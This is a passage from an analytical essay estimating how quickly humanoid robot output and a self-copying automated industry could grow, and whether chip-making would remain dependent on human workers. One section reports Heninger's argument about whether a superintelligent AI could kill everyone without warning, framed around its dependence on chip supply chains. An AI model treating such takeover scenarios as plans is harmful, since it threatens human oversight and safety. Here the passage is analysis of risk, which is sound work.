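Tesla is now trying such a conversion at Fremont, California, where it stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in early May 2026 and gave the space to Optimus. Citing The Information, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Tesla eventually wants to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. If it makes that many in a space that used to produce two slow-selling cars, Todd's method will look much better than the floor-space comparison.

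Tesla cleared out its old car lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), but in October it still had about 10,000 components and production parts to debug. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least another year. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that in December he told shareholders to expect a useful robot, made at scale, around the end of 2027. That would be about a year and a half after the last cars on those lines, roughly twice as long as Ford needed to change from one kind of car to another.

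Lambert says the trouble has included fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers who can't maintain quality at volume. A reader had warned Todd that the flow of parts limits production far more often than the factory does. The reader thought robots were less like cars than like surgical robots, which need fine tolerances in every joint and careful calibration of the whole machine. They guessed that scaling up would take 20 years.

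Todd accepts that building enough robots would take much longer if car plants proved unsuitable. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year takes 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year. Starting from the 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026, it would take about 14 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions.

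Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested a faster expansion in a reply to Todd. He guessed that output might grow about tenfold a year and reach a billion robots in five years if people ran the expansion with the urgency of the Second World War. He thought it would take about one year if superintelligent AI directed every part of the expansion and governments waived the usual rules.

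The five-year guess requires faster growth than any case in Denain and Rivière's table. American tank production grew by a factor of about four and a half each year. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes nearly eight years.

Kokotajlo bases his one-year guess on how much time people lose to inexperience and slow decisions. A superintelligence could study two decades of records from carmakers and robot companies, and might produce a plan for refitting existing factories within a week. Six months later, those factories could be making a million robots a year. He points out that SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, although both face the same physical obstacles, and he expects a superintelligence to be faster than SpaceX by at least the same factor.

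The comparison with SpaceX is good evidence that better management can make a project several times faster. But building a billion humanoids to the design whose cost Denain and Rivière estimate would require a two-thousandfold increase in the world's supply of reducers, and SpaceX never had to expand the supply of a component that much. In a single year, even Chinese builders would have time for only one round of new factories. A superintelligence would therefore have to design a robot without reducers, or make them on machines that already exist, such as those that cut gears for cars. It might manage either, but Kokotajlo's estimate depends on it doing one or the other.

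| Forecast | Who runs the expansion | What sets the limit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | People | Factory building times and the supply of reducers | 1.5 to 10 million a year after three years |
| Todd | People, perhaps with help from AI | The weight of goods that car plants can handle | About 1 billion a year within five years |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligent AI | The time to plan and refit existing factories | About 1 billion a year after one year |

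The first two rows differ partly because they are for different dates. Two more years of growth at 3.5 to 5.5 times a year would raise Denain and Rivière's range to between about 20 million and 300 million. The rest of the gap comes mostly from Todd's assumption that parts suppliers can keep up with the car plants. Kokotajlo differs from both mainly in assuming that a superintelligence is in charge, so his forecast applies only if superintelligence arrives before the robots.

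### Robots that work but don't spread

Lee objects to fast forecasts, arguing that even robots that work can be slow to spread, as Starship's delivery robots have been. Those robots are only boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, far simpler than a humanoid.

His other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. About ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The technology now works, but in the debate with Cotra, Lee says he still expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time. For humanoids, Lee estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

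The Waymo example is better evidence about reliability than about approval. A taxi company needs permission to use public streets, whereas the owner of a mine or a fab controls the site and could fence the robots off from people. But even there, a robot that handles 99% of situations is a poor replacement for the last worker.

Lee's range is also closer to Denain and Rivière's than it first appears, because its low end, ten years, is roughly what their numbers imply for a billion robots if growth continues. If factories reach 3 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand jumps, and output then doubles every year, they would have built 100 million robots about six to eight years after the jump. They would have built a billion after nine to eleven years, and would then be making some 700 million a year.

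Lee and Cotra disagree more about when to start counting. Cotra points out that companies already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands, so with good enough AI the question is how many bodies are needed. Lee starts from a prototype that nobody has built yet. When Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate a steady yearly doubling of good robots, Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it has begun, but he still worried about how often the robots would break.

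### How long each robot lasts

If factories make *P* robots a year and each works for *L* years, the number in service cannot exceed *P* × *L* for long. The table shows what this means for the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range and for a workforce of 50 million.

| Working life | Robots that 10 million a year can sustain | Yearly output needed to sustain 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 190,000 | 2.6 billion |
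| 1 year | 10 million | 50 million |
| 3 years | 30 million | 17 million |
| 10 years | 100 million | 5 million |

Todd's assumed robot lifespan of three years amounts to about 26,000 hours of continuous work. A car driven for an hour a day runs for about 5,500 hours in 15 years. So Todd assumes a robot can run for several times as many hours as a typical car, although he also allows a third of its purchase price each year for maintenance.

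A short working life matters less while output is growing quickly, because most of the robots are new. If output doubles every *D* years and each robot lasts *L* years, the share of all robots ever made that still work is 1 − 2^(−*L*/*D*). With yearly doubling, that share is 88% for robots that last three years, 50% for robots that last one year, and about 1% for robots that last a week. A boom could therefore fill factories with robots that wear out fairly quickly, and the full cost of replacing them would become clear only once growth slowed.

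Owners would normally repair a broken robot rather than scrap it, so breakdowns would create demand for labour instead of new robots. If each of 50 million robots needed two hours of repairs a week, the work would occupy 2.5 million full-time technicians. Unless robots could do those repairs themselves, the technicians would have to be people. Lee thinks AI would need tens of millions of robots, though he grants that if it needed only a thousand, it could tolerate weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing them.

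## How fast could an automated industry copy itself?

Denain and Rivière's forecasts of robot production assume that people build and run the factories. If robots did that work, and also mined the ore and made the steel and machine tools, the industry could grow without waiting for more workers. Its growth rate would depend on how long a set of machines takes to make a copy of itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would take roughly a year. Binder reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data.

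### Why growth would speed up

Today, a new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so an economy that adds machines faster than workers soon has idle machines. According to Binder, this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

Economists often write output as *Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents are typical values. If *L* stays fixed, doubling *K* raises output by only 26% but doubles the number of machines that wear out each year. Each added machine raises output by less than the one before, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

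If factories can make workers too, *L* can double along with *K*, which doubles output. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, or *Y* = *AK*, where *A* now means the yearly output from each dollar of machines. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock's yearly growth rate is *sA* − *d*. Suppose $2 of machines make $1 of goods a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by 20% a year and doubles in a little under four years.

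An industry that grew by 1% a year would pass Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, as would one that doubled every year. But speed matters because people would still be needed until there were enough machines to replace them.

Once machines can do every job, an automated industry can copy itself without new inventions. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of full automation, conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not be enough to cause it.

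### A year to double

Davidson and Hadshar first imagine that humanoid robots can do all physical work but must build their factories from scratch, without human help. They estimate the doubling time in two ways.

One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using about $5.4 trillion of capital. (The research note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions. Binder's 2026 technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion.) If manufacturers paid no wages and reinvested everything, they would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce as much value as all their capital. If each new machine also started working immediately, compounding would shorten this to about 1.4 years.

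The comparison is crude. Much of the $2.6 trillion is food, clothing and other goods that cannot make anything, and manufacturers also buy ore and electricity from industries whose capital is not included in the $5.4 trillion. Both points suggest a longer doubling time. But many factories stand idle at night, and robots could run them around the clock, which could shorten it.

The other estimate uses the time a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But its earnings can buy a second robot only if some factory has the machines and materials to make it, so the payback time can be misleading. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy in his full model takes about a year to double because robots are only a small part of what it has to copy.

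Davidson and Hadshar then correct for differences between the real world and their imaginary case. The robots would not have to start from nothing, because people would help to make them and existing factories could switch to making them. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Those products are weaker evidence than they look, because their makers could buy steel, glass and power from an economy that was itself growing slowly, while an industry copying all of its own parts would have no such supplier.

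The note's conclusion is tentative. Most of the text gives a doubling time of about a year, but one passage in the appendix gives "a few years". Either would be faster than the latest doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years.

### Getting cheaper with practice

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster. If a robot and the machines that make it become half as expensive to build, the same industry can build twice as many each year, so its growth rate doubles. Costs usually fall as producers gain experience, and the relationship between cumulative production and cost is called an experience curve. The table gives figures that Davidson and Hadshar collected from studies of past industries.

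| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer and other hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every *k* doublings, then the doubling after *n* others takes 2^(−*n*/*k*) years. Small differences in *k* have a large effect by the time the industry has doubled nine times, to 512 times its original size.

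| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow 512-fold | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 9 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.5 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

The last row is hard to believe, since no factory is built in 17 hours, and the data behind it are poor. The figure for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that does not publish its raw data. The figure for chips comes from a study that compared costs with cumulative research spending instead of the number of chips made. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar thought that chip-makers needed about two doublings of actual production to halve their costs, ten times the figure in the table.

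Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, a billion times the number of humanoids already built. If the growth curves are extended to that point, robots double every few days in their cautious case and in less than a second in their most aggressive one. They use animals as a check on what is physically possible. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, but unlike an automated industry, animals do not have to build chip fabs.

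The argument for some acceleration is still sound, because production costs have fallen with experience in many industries. Its main weakness, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, is that other kinds of equipment might not get cheaper as quickly as robots. If robots became ten times cheaper while power plants stayed the same price, power plants would limit the growth of both.

### Growing in proportion

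Suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and materials. One machine working in a factory takes three months to make another machine, using up a tonne of material, and one machine working in a mine takes 21 months to dig that tonne. Each new machine therefore takes 24 machine-months of work. If nothing wears out and there are seven machines in mines for every one in factories, the number of machines can grow by 1/24 a month, doubling about every 17 months.

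| Change to the example | Work for each new machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 21 = 24 months | 17 months |
| Factories work twice as fast | 1.5 + 21 = 22.5 months | 16 months |
| Factories make machines instantly | 0 + 21 = 21 months | 15 months |
| Mines work twice as fast | 3 + 10.5 = 13.5 months | 9 months |

The slow industry sets the pace for both. Even perfect factories save only two months, while better mines nearly halve the doubling time.

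The economy also needs to start with the right mix of machines. Suppose it starts with 50 machines in factories and 50 in mines. The mines dig only enough material to keep one factory machine in seven busy. The best plan is to send every new machine to the mines until they have seven times as many machines as the factories, which takes almost three and a half years. Only then can both industries grow together at the full rate.

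### Four hundred industries

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth rate, and the mix of industries that achieves it, for an economy of any size. Binder applies his method to American input-output tables. For every industry, output has to cover three uses:

*x* = *Ux* + *Wx* + *gCx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *Ux* is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. *Wx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *Cx* is the stock of equipment and buildings that the industries need, which must grow at the rate *g*. Nothing goes to households or abroad. Only one growth rate satisfies the equation with every industry producing something, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain.

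The tables describe 402 industries in 2017, and Binder can match goods to industries for 398 of them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he replaces human labour by making every industry buy computing, plus robots for its physical jobs. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working all hours, replaces about four people. He also assumes a server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people.

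The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. "Emergency" means running every plant as a country would in wartime, with stops for maintenance. Binder expects robots to do somewhat better.

| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
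| Industries pay for robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 months | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

These results support the summary in Binder's essay that an automated economy would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. The essay also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. The series gives 26 months in the emergency case because it includes delays and costlier mining, and uses an economist's formula for how much people would choose to save.

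Estimates for other rich countries are similar. With free labour and current working hours, the doubling time ranges from 1 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder distrusts. He could not find reliable figures for China, which makes many of the world's robots, but he expects growth there to be somewhat faster.

The cost of robots matters more than the essay suggests. In Binder's own tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time by about 70%, to 18 months in the emergency case, though he writes that it would not change the growth rate significantly. Such an increase is easy to imagine, because a $100,000 robot that worked at a third of the assumed speed would cost ten times as much for the same work. An economy that doubled every 18 months would still be growing extraordinarily fast.

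Poor durability could be a bigger problem. By Binder's figures, one robot saves about $280,000 a year in wages, but if each robot lasted only a week, as in Lee's example of the failing elbow motor, replacements would cost about $1.6 million a year.

### Waiting for buildings

A construction delay slows growth more when the economy is growing quickly. The machines that enter service today come from resources that owners committed earlier, when the economy was smaller. An economy that would grow at a rate *a* without delays grows at the rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*) if each investment takes *L* years to enter service.

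An economy that would double every 10 months without construction delays would take 17 months with a one-year delay. If its machines then became twice as productive, the doubling time would fall to 11 months rather than halve. Cheaper robots would therefore speed up growth less and less unless construction also became faster.

Most large factories take one to two years to build, but the average delay between using materials and finishing the factory is about half that, because builders use some materials on the first day and others just before they finish. Even with an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's economy doubles in 18 months under emergency working. Construction times within the normal range therefore don't change the doubling time much.

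Binder thinks an automated economy could grow faster than these figures suggest because it would not have to copy the methods of 2017. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such an economy could double in four to eight months using only existing or historical methods. He is most confident that it could do without things only human workers need, such as office buildings. That change alone gives a doubling time of about nine months if builders work as fast as the best do today.

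Other gains would come from cheaper, flimsier equipment and older production methods. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, so a steel mill from that year needed less capital per tonne of steel. If robots provided cheap labour, the older methods could be better. These gains are much less certain, since Binder has to guess how much cheaper engineers could make each type of equipment and whether goods from different decades are comparable.

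### What the model implies about order

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables for forecasting, and they have a good record at it. In 1945, he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. But Binder's economy would differ from today's much more than the American economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Robots and data centres together would account for less than 2%.

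Moving to that mix would take several years. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change across 71 sectors. In the model, machinery and metals start small and double within months, while construction takes longer to double and electricity takes about four years. The early steps are nearly the same whether an investor ultimately wants more robots, houses or weapons. Over a long enough period, the fastest way to get any of them is to build up the industries that make machines and switch to the desired product near the end.

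Converting existing factories would not help as much as Davidson and Hadshar expect. When Binder let his model dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts, electricity output doubled at most a few months sooner. People were still using most of the capital, and much of what could be spared was housing and shops. Car plants might still switch quickly to making robots, as Tesla is trying to do, but the robots could not be used until there was enough electricity to run them.

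A society reluctant to invest in automated industry would delay its expansion by years, but not by many decades, provided that it let the industry keep reinvesting. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put 13% of American output each year into a separate automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output then doubles in about five years, or in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%.

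Under emergency conditions, Binder's model has about 20 million robots working after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. He concludes that making robots is a smaller constraint than supplying energy and raw materials. But the model has only 71 sectors and groups gear-makers with the rest of machinery, so it could not show the shortage of precision gear reducers that worries Denain and Rivière.

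The model also cannot show which industry machines would take over first, because Binder has them take over every industry on the same day. It does show what would happen if one industry lagged. If the mines in the two-industry example still needed people and no more people were available, the mines would dig the same amount each month, however fast the factories became. The stock of machines would then grow by a fixed number each month instead of doubling at regular intervals.

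Explosive growth cannot last unless machines can do the essential work in every industry that has to grow. Automating one industry early produces a burst of output, followed by shortages in the industries that lag behind. Those shortages raise prices and wages there, so firms gain more from automating those industries next. This would tend to shorten the time between steps, unless the remaining work was hard to automate for reasons that money could not overcome.

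### Objections

All these estimates start from the point when robots and AI can do the necessary work at a reasonable cost. Vasco Grilo (2026), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder largely accepts this. He argues that forecasts of slow growth amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen, which might be right.

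The economists Jones and Tonetti show how slowly automation could raise output. In their model, machines take over more tasks each year, but the tasks left to people limit it. Accelerating automation makes output just 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be. They call the paper very preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines would take over tasks. The dates therefore deserve little weight, though the explanation deserves more. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks for a while, but this works only if enough of them can do those tasks.

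Another criticism targets the assumption that doubling all the machines doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces several forecasts of explosive growth to the equation *Y* = *AK*, in which extra capital never brings diminishing returns. Binder's model is far more detailed, but it also assumes that an industry twice the size needs exactly twice the inputs. That is reasonable for factories, because a builder can put up a second one like the first, but less so for mines, because miners extract the best ore first.

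Davidson and Hadshar argued that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. One reader objected that energy and raw material prices would soar as soon as demand jumped. Another replied that the supply of good land did limit growth for most of history.

Binder considers copper the most restrictive of the common metals, so it is a good test of whether metals would limit growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, ore today contains about 0.5% copper. Doubling the economy would push miners to ore with about 0.37%, which takes 1.4 times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. A tenfold expansion would push them to about 0.15% and 3.3 times as much equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them rises by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000.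 Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires would have to be thicker. Metals therefore look unlikely to prevent the first few doublings, which may be enough for AI production to replace its human workers.

Demand might run out first. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Buyers would be easy to find for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted. Another reader suggested that the owners might compete in an arms race, which has no natural limit, but the first reader considered this a special case rather than the normal course of an economy.

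Binder has done least to answer an objection about computer chips. A reader argued that cutting-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year, because it is very complex and expands slowly. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that investors could compensate for long construction times by building more plants at once. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry so much.

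A sector with a small share of capital can still limit how fast the whole industry copies itself. In the two-industry example, the mines would do this even if their output were cheap, because factories cannot make machines without material. Binder accepted that his model might hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector, and said he had not investigated this in detail. Another reader suggested that manufacturers could quickly expand production of older chips, and that the difficulty would lie in the lithography machines used to print the most advanced ones.

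## Would chip-making be the last industry to need people?

Chips are a small share of the machinery in Binder's automated economy, but every robot, power plant and data centre in it needs them. An industry that could copy everything except its chips would stop growing when the supply of chips ran out, and would shrink as its existing chips failed. Advanced chips are among the hardest things people make, so chip-making is an obvious candidate for the last industry to need people.

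Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used this difficulty to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone at once without warning. He thinks that would be suicide for the AI. He estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which each step depends on a few firms in different parts of the world. Much of these firms' expertise is unwritten. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

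Lee makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, but the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thinks restarting the fabs could easily take decades, though this is a guess and he admits that he doesn't know the industry well. The survivors would have good hands and general intelligence, which robots might lack, so any delay would come from missing knowledge.

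### From quartz to a finished accelerator

Cotra would like someone to map which jobs in AI production people still do. The table sketches part of that map by following one AI accelerator, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz to pure silicon | Crush, heat and purify the material under automatic control | Work the mines, load furnaces, mend equipment |
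| Silicon to wafers | Pull a single crystal from molten silicon, then saw it into thin discs and polish them | Load the crucibles, set up and repair the machines |
| Wafers to processors and memory | Carry wafers between tools; print, etch and inspect the circuits | Adjust the process, trace faults, repair the tools |
| Packaging | Join the processor and its memory on a shared base | Set up and repair the line, arrange shipping between countries |
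| Final assembly | Mount the chips on boards and test them | Fit boards and cables into servers |

Machines already move most of the material inside an advanced fab. In one warehouse at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, a robot unpacks the boxes of raw wafers and a driverless vehicle carries them. TSMC's *An Admired Employer* reports that this cut the weight warehouse staff handle by 95%. Automated transport systems then carry wafers between tools and between neighbouring fabs, according to TSMC's *Intelligent Operations*. A central computer system coordinates the company's six largest sites, which TSMC says could process more than 13 million wafers in 2025.

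Even so, TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, made up of 40,477 professionals, 24,404 technicians, 10,207 assistants and 8,737 managers. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reports more than 90,000 now. If AI automates thinking before physical work, it would take over much of what the professionals and managers do while technicians were still mending machines. If one robot could replace one technician, replacing them all would take about as many robots as the world's humanoid makers shipped in the first half of 2026. TSMC's fabs still need people mainly because too few robots have the right skills, and the total number of robots matters much less.

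The machines inside the fab depend on many more people. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a lithography machine uses to print patterns on the wafer. To make this light, the machine fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, according to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. The company sold 327 lithography machines that year, or one for about every 135 employees, not counting its suppliers' staff.

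ASML also services and upgrades the machines it has sold, which brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. heise online's *Lithography systems* explains that some upgrades make a machine print faster, so repairs account for less than a quarter of sales. ASML says its support engineers use AI diagnostics to make preventive maintenance more efficient. Engineers still have to replace parts themselves, even though AI can help them decide which ones.

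An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the American office that subsidises chip factories, says in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that only three firms make this general type of memory. Processors made in Arizona often go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, t.media reports.

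Few people in the industry expect this chain to run without human workers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, Mark da Silva of the trade association SEMI says that "lights-out" factories, which need nobody inside, are not realistic. He also doubts that all fabs will become autonomous at the same time, because many make older kinds of chips on equipment that doesn't support modern automation. His view is useful evidence about today's fabs, but he gives no reason why people would always be necessary.

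The incentive to replace people in fabs is strong. In the *Asterisk* debate, Lee asked whether a fab would run much faster without its workers. Cotra answered that most of the gain would come from being able to build more fabs. Reports of labour shortages support her answer. TweakTown reports that TSMC has 24 fabs under construction and that a shortage of workers could slow them. Semiconductor Engineering cites a McKinsey forecast that the industry will be short of 100,000 workers each in the United States and Europe, and more than 200,000 in Asia and the Pacific.

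Small suppliers may well need people long after the fabs do not, because the incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. A company that employs 30 people to make one specialised chemical would save little by automating their work, and might not be able to afford the engineers to do it. Kim encountered a similar problem when he tried to attract suppliers to the United States. Taiwanese firms told him to come back when there was a third fab, because two would not buy enough to justify a new plant. Yet a small supplier can hold up everything else. During the pandemic chip shortage, executives told Kim about billion-dollar cruise ships that shipyards couldn't finish because they lacked $2,000 worth of chips.

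### Can machines make all their own parts?

In 1980 a group of engineers at a NASA summer study on automation in space asked whether a factory could do without suppliers altogether. The study's leaders had wanted to avoid the controversial subject of machines that copy themselves. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), NASA's head, Robert Frosch, came in the third week and insisted that the study include it, and four participants broke away to form their own team. An earlier NASA working group had calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while machinery that could also copy itself would need less than 20 years.

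*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the study's final report, describes the team's design. A 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon, dig up soil, extract metals and build more of itself. The hardest requirement was closure, the factory's ability to make all the parts and materials it needs. The team divided closure into matter, energy and information. The dependence on a few key firms that Heninger describes is a problem of matter closure. Unwritten expertise is a problem of information closure, because a factory that needs advice from an outside expert cannot copy itself unaided.

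Closure may be possible even though every part requires a machine with parts of its own, because many machines share the same parts and one machine can make many kinds of part. Suppose a factory uses *N* kinds of part, and making each kind adds *r* new kinds on average, which in turn add more. The total is *N* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals *N*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in all if *r* were 0.5, and 100,000 if *r* were 0.99.

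The world economy is a closed set, since its machines and workers make all of its machines. The NASA team did not know how small such a set could be. Governments face a milder version of the question when they try to make chips without foreign help. Officials asked Kim whether $39 billion in subsidies could free the United States from relying on China and Taiwan. He said no, and that even $3 trillion would only "maybe" be enough. At the current rate, the whole industry would take about 20 years to invest $3 trillion. Kim was speaking loosely, but he had seen the companies' applications for the subsidies.

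A factory that cannot reach full closure might still run for a long time on stored imports. The NASA report calls such imports "vitamin parts", and its examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had suggested that space factories not designed to copy themselves could make 90% to 96% of what they needed by mass.

Suppose an automated industry begins with 1,000 tonnes of machines and a stockpile of 1,000 tonnes of imports. At 99% closure, each tonne of new machines uses 10 kilograms of imports, so the stockpile is enough for 100,000 tonnes of new machines. If nothing wears out, the industry can grow from 1,000 tonnes to 101,000, which is between six and seven doublings.

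| Closure by mass | New machines that 1,000 tonnes of imports support | Doublings before the imports run out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes | 3.5 |
| 99% | 100,000 tonnes | 6.7 |
| 99.9% | 1 million tonnes | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 10 million tonnes | 13.3 |

Each tenfold cut in imports allows a little over three more doublings. If the industry doubled every year, moving from 99% to 99.9% closure would extend its growth by only about three years.

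An industry that uses up its stored imports on growth has none left to replace machines as they wear out. Suppose a tenth of the machines wear out each year. At 99% closure, an industry that stayed at 1,000 tonnes would need one tonne of imports a year, so its store would last a thousand years if nothing in it decayed. An industry that grew to 100,000 tonnes would need about 100 tonnes of imports a year just to replace worn-out machines. If it had spent its whole store on growth, it would start to shrink immediately.

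Mass is a poor measure of difficulty, because the last 1% could contain all the chips. The NASA team compared three lists of the chemical elements a factory might need and found that the last part of closure required by far the most processing. On every list, the factory could reach more than 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used 84, because some of the extra elements are very scarce in lunar soil.

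These numbers are for a factory that nobody built, and the team's parts lists were rough. NASA declined to fund the work after Frosch left. The lesson still applies to chips, though. Most of an industry could become independent of human labour long before the rest, and a simpler design can make the rest much easier to automate. People who doubt that chip-making would hold AI back for long have four main replies, one of which relies on simpler design.

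### Training AI on the unwritten knowledge

Cotra's main answer to Lee is that companies would train AI on the specialists' knowledge before the specialists left, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that future AIs might learn efficiently enough to need much less of this knowledge. Faced with an unfamiliar machine, they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

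Fabs are better places for AI to learn from than most workplaces. Semiconductor Engineering reports that each tool produces terabytes of data a day. If a technician changes a setting and fewer chips fail as a result, the records may show both the change and its effect, even if the technician can't explain why it worked. Brooks's complaint about robot hands, that nobody has a good way to record touch, applies more to repair work than to adjusting settings.

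Some firms already try to preserve what their experts know. The software company Tignis sells a system in which senior engineers write rules for spotting trouble and explain them in comments. If a rule is triggered ten years later, the engineer on duty can see what its author was worried about. The system can hold only what engineers can put into words. Its advocate in the article is Tignis's marketing chief, who also thinks AI still needs human insight to find the best solution.

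TSMC's lead over Samsung is the usual evidence that such knowledge is hard to transfer. The blogger dnhkng claims that more than 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, against about 50% of Samsung's, although both firms buy ASML's machines and spend similar amounts on research. Companies guard these figures closely, so a personal blog is a weak source for them. The firms also used different transistor designs for that generation of chips, and Samsung's was arguably harder to make. Still, Samsung is rich and experienced, and it seems to have spent years failing to match TSMC.

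TSMC's new factory in Arizona is evidence on the other side. Kim says it had a rough start but now makes 4-nanometre chips with competitive yields (the share of chips that work). TSMC was prepared for this kind of transfer. *TSMC Offers a Peek at 'Global Gigafab' Process Replication Program* (Shilov, 2024) describes the company's strategy for reproducing manufacturing processes across its fabs. TSMC also sent thousands of employees to Arizona, and according to dnhkng it gave American engineers 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan.

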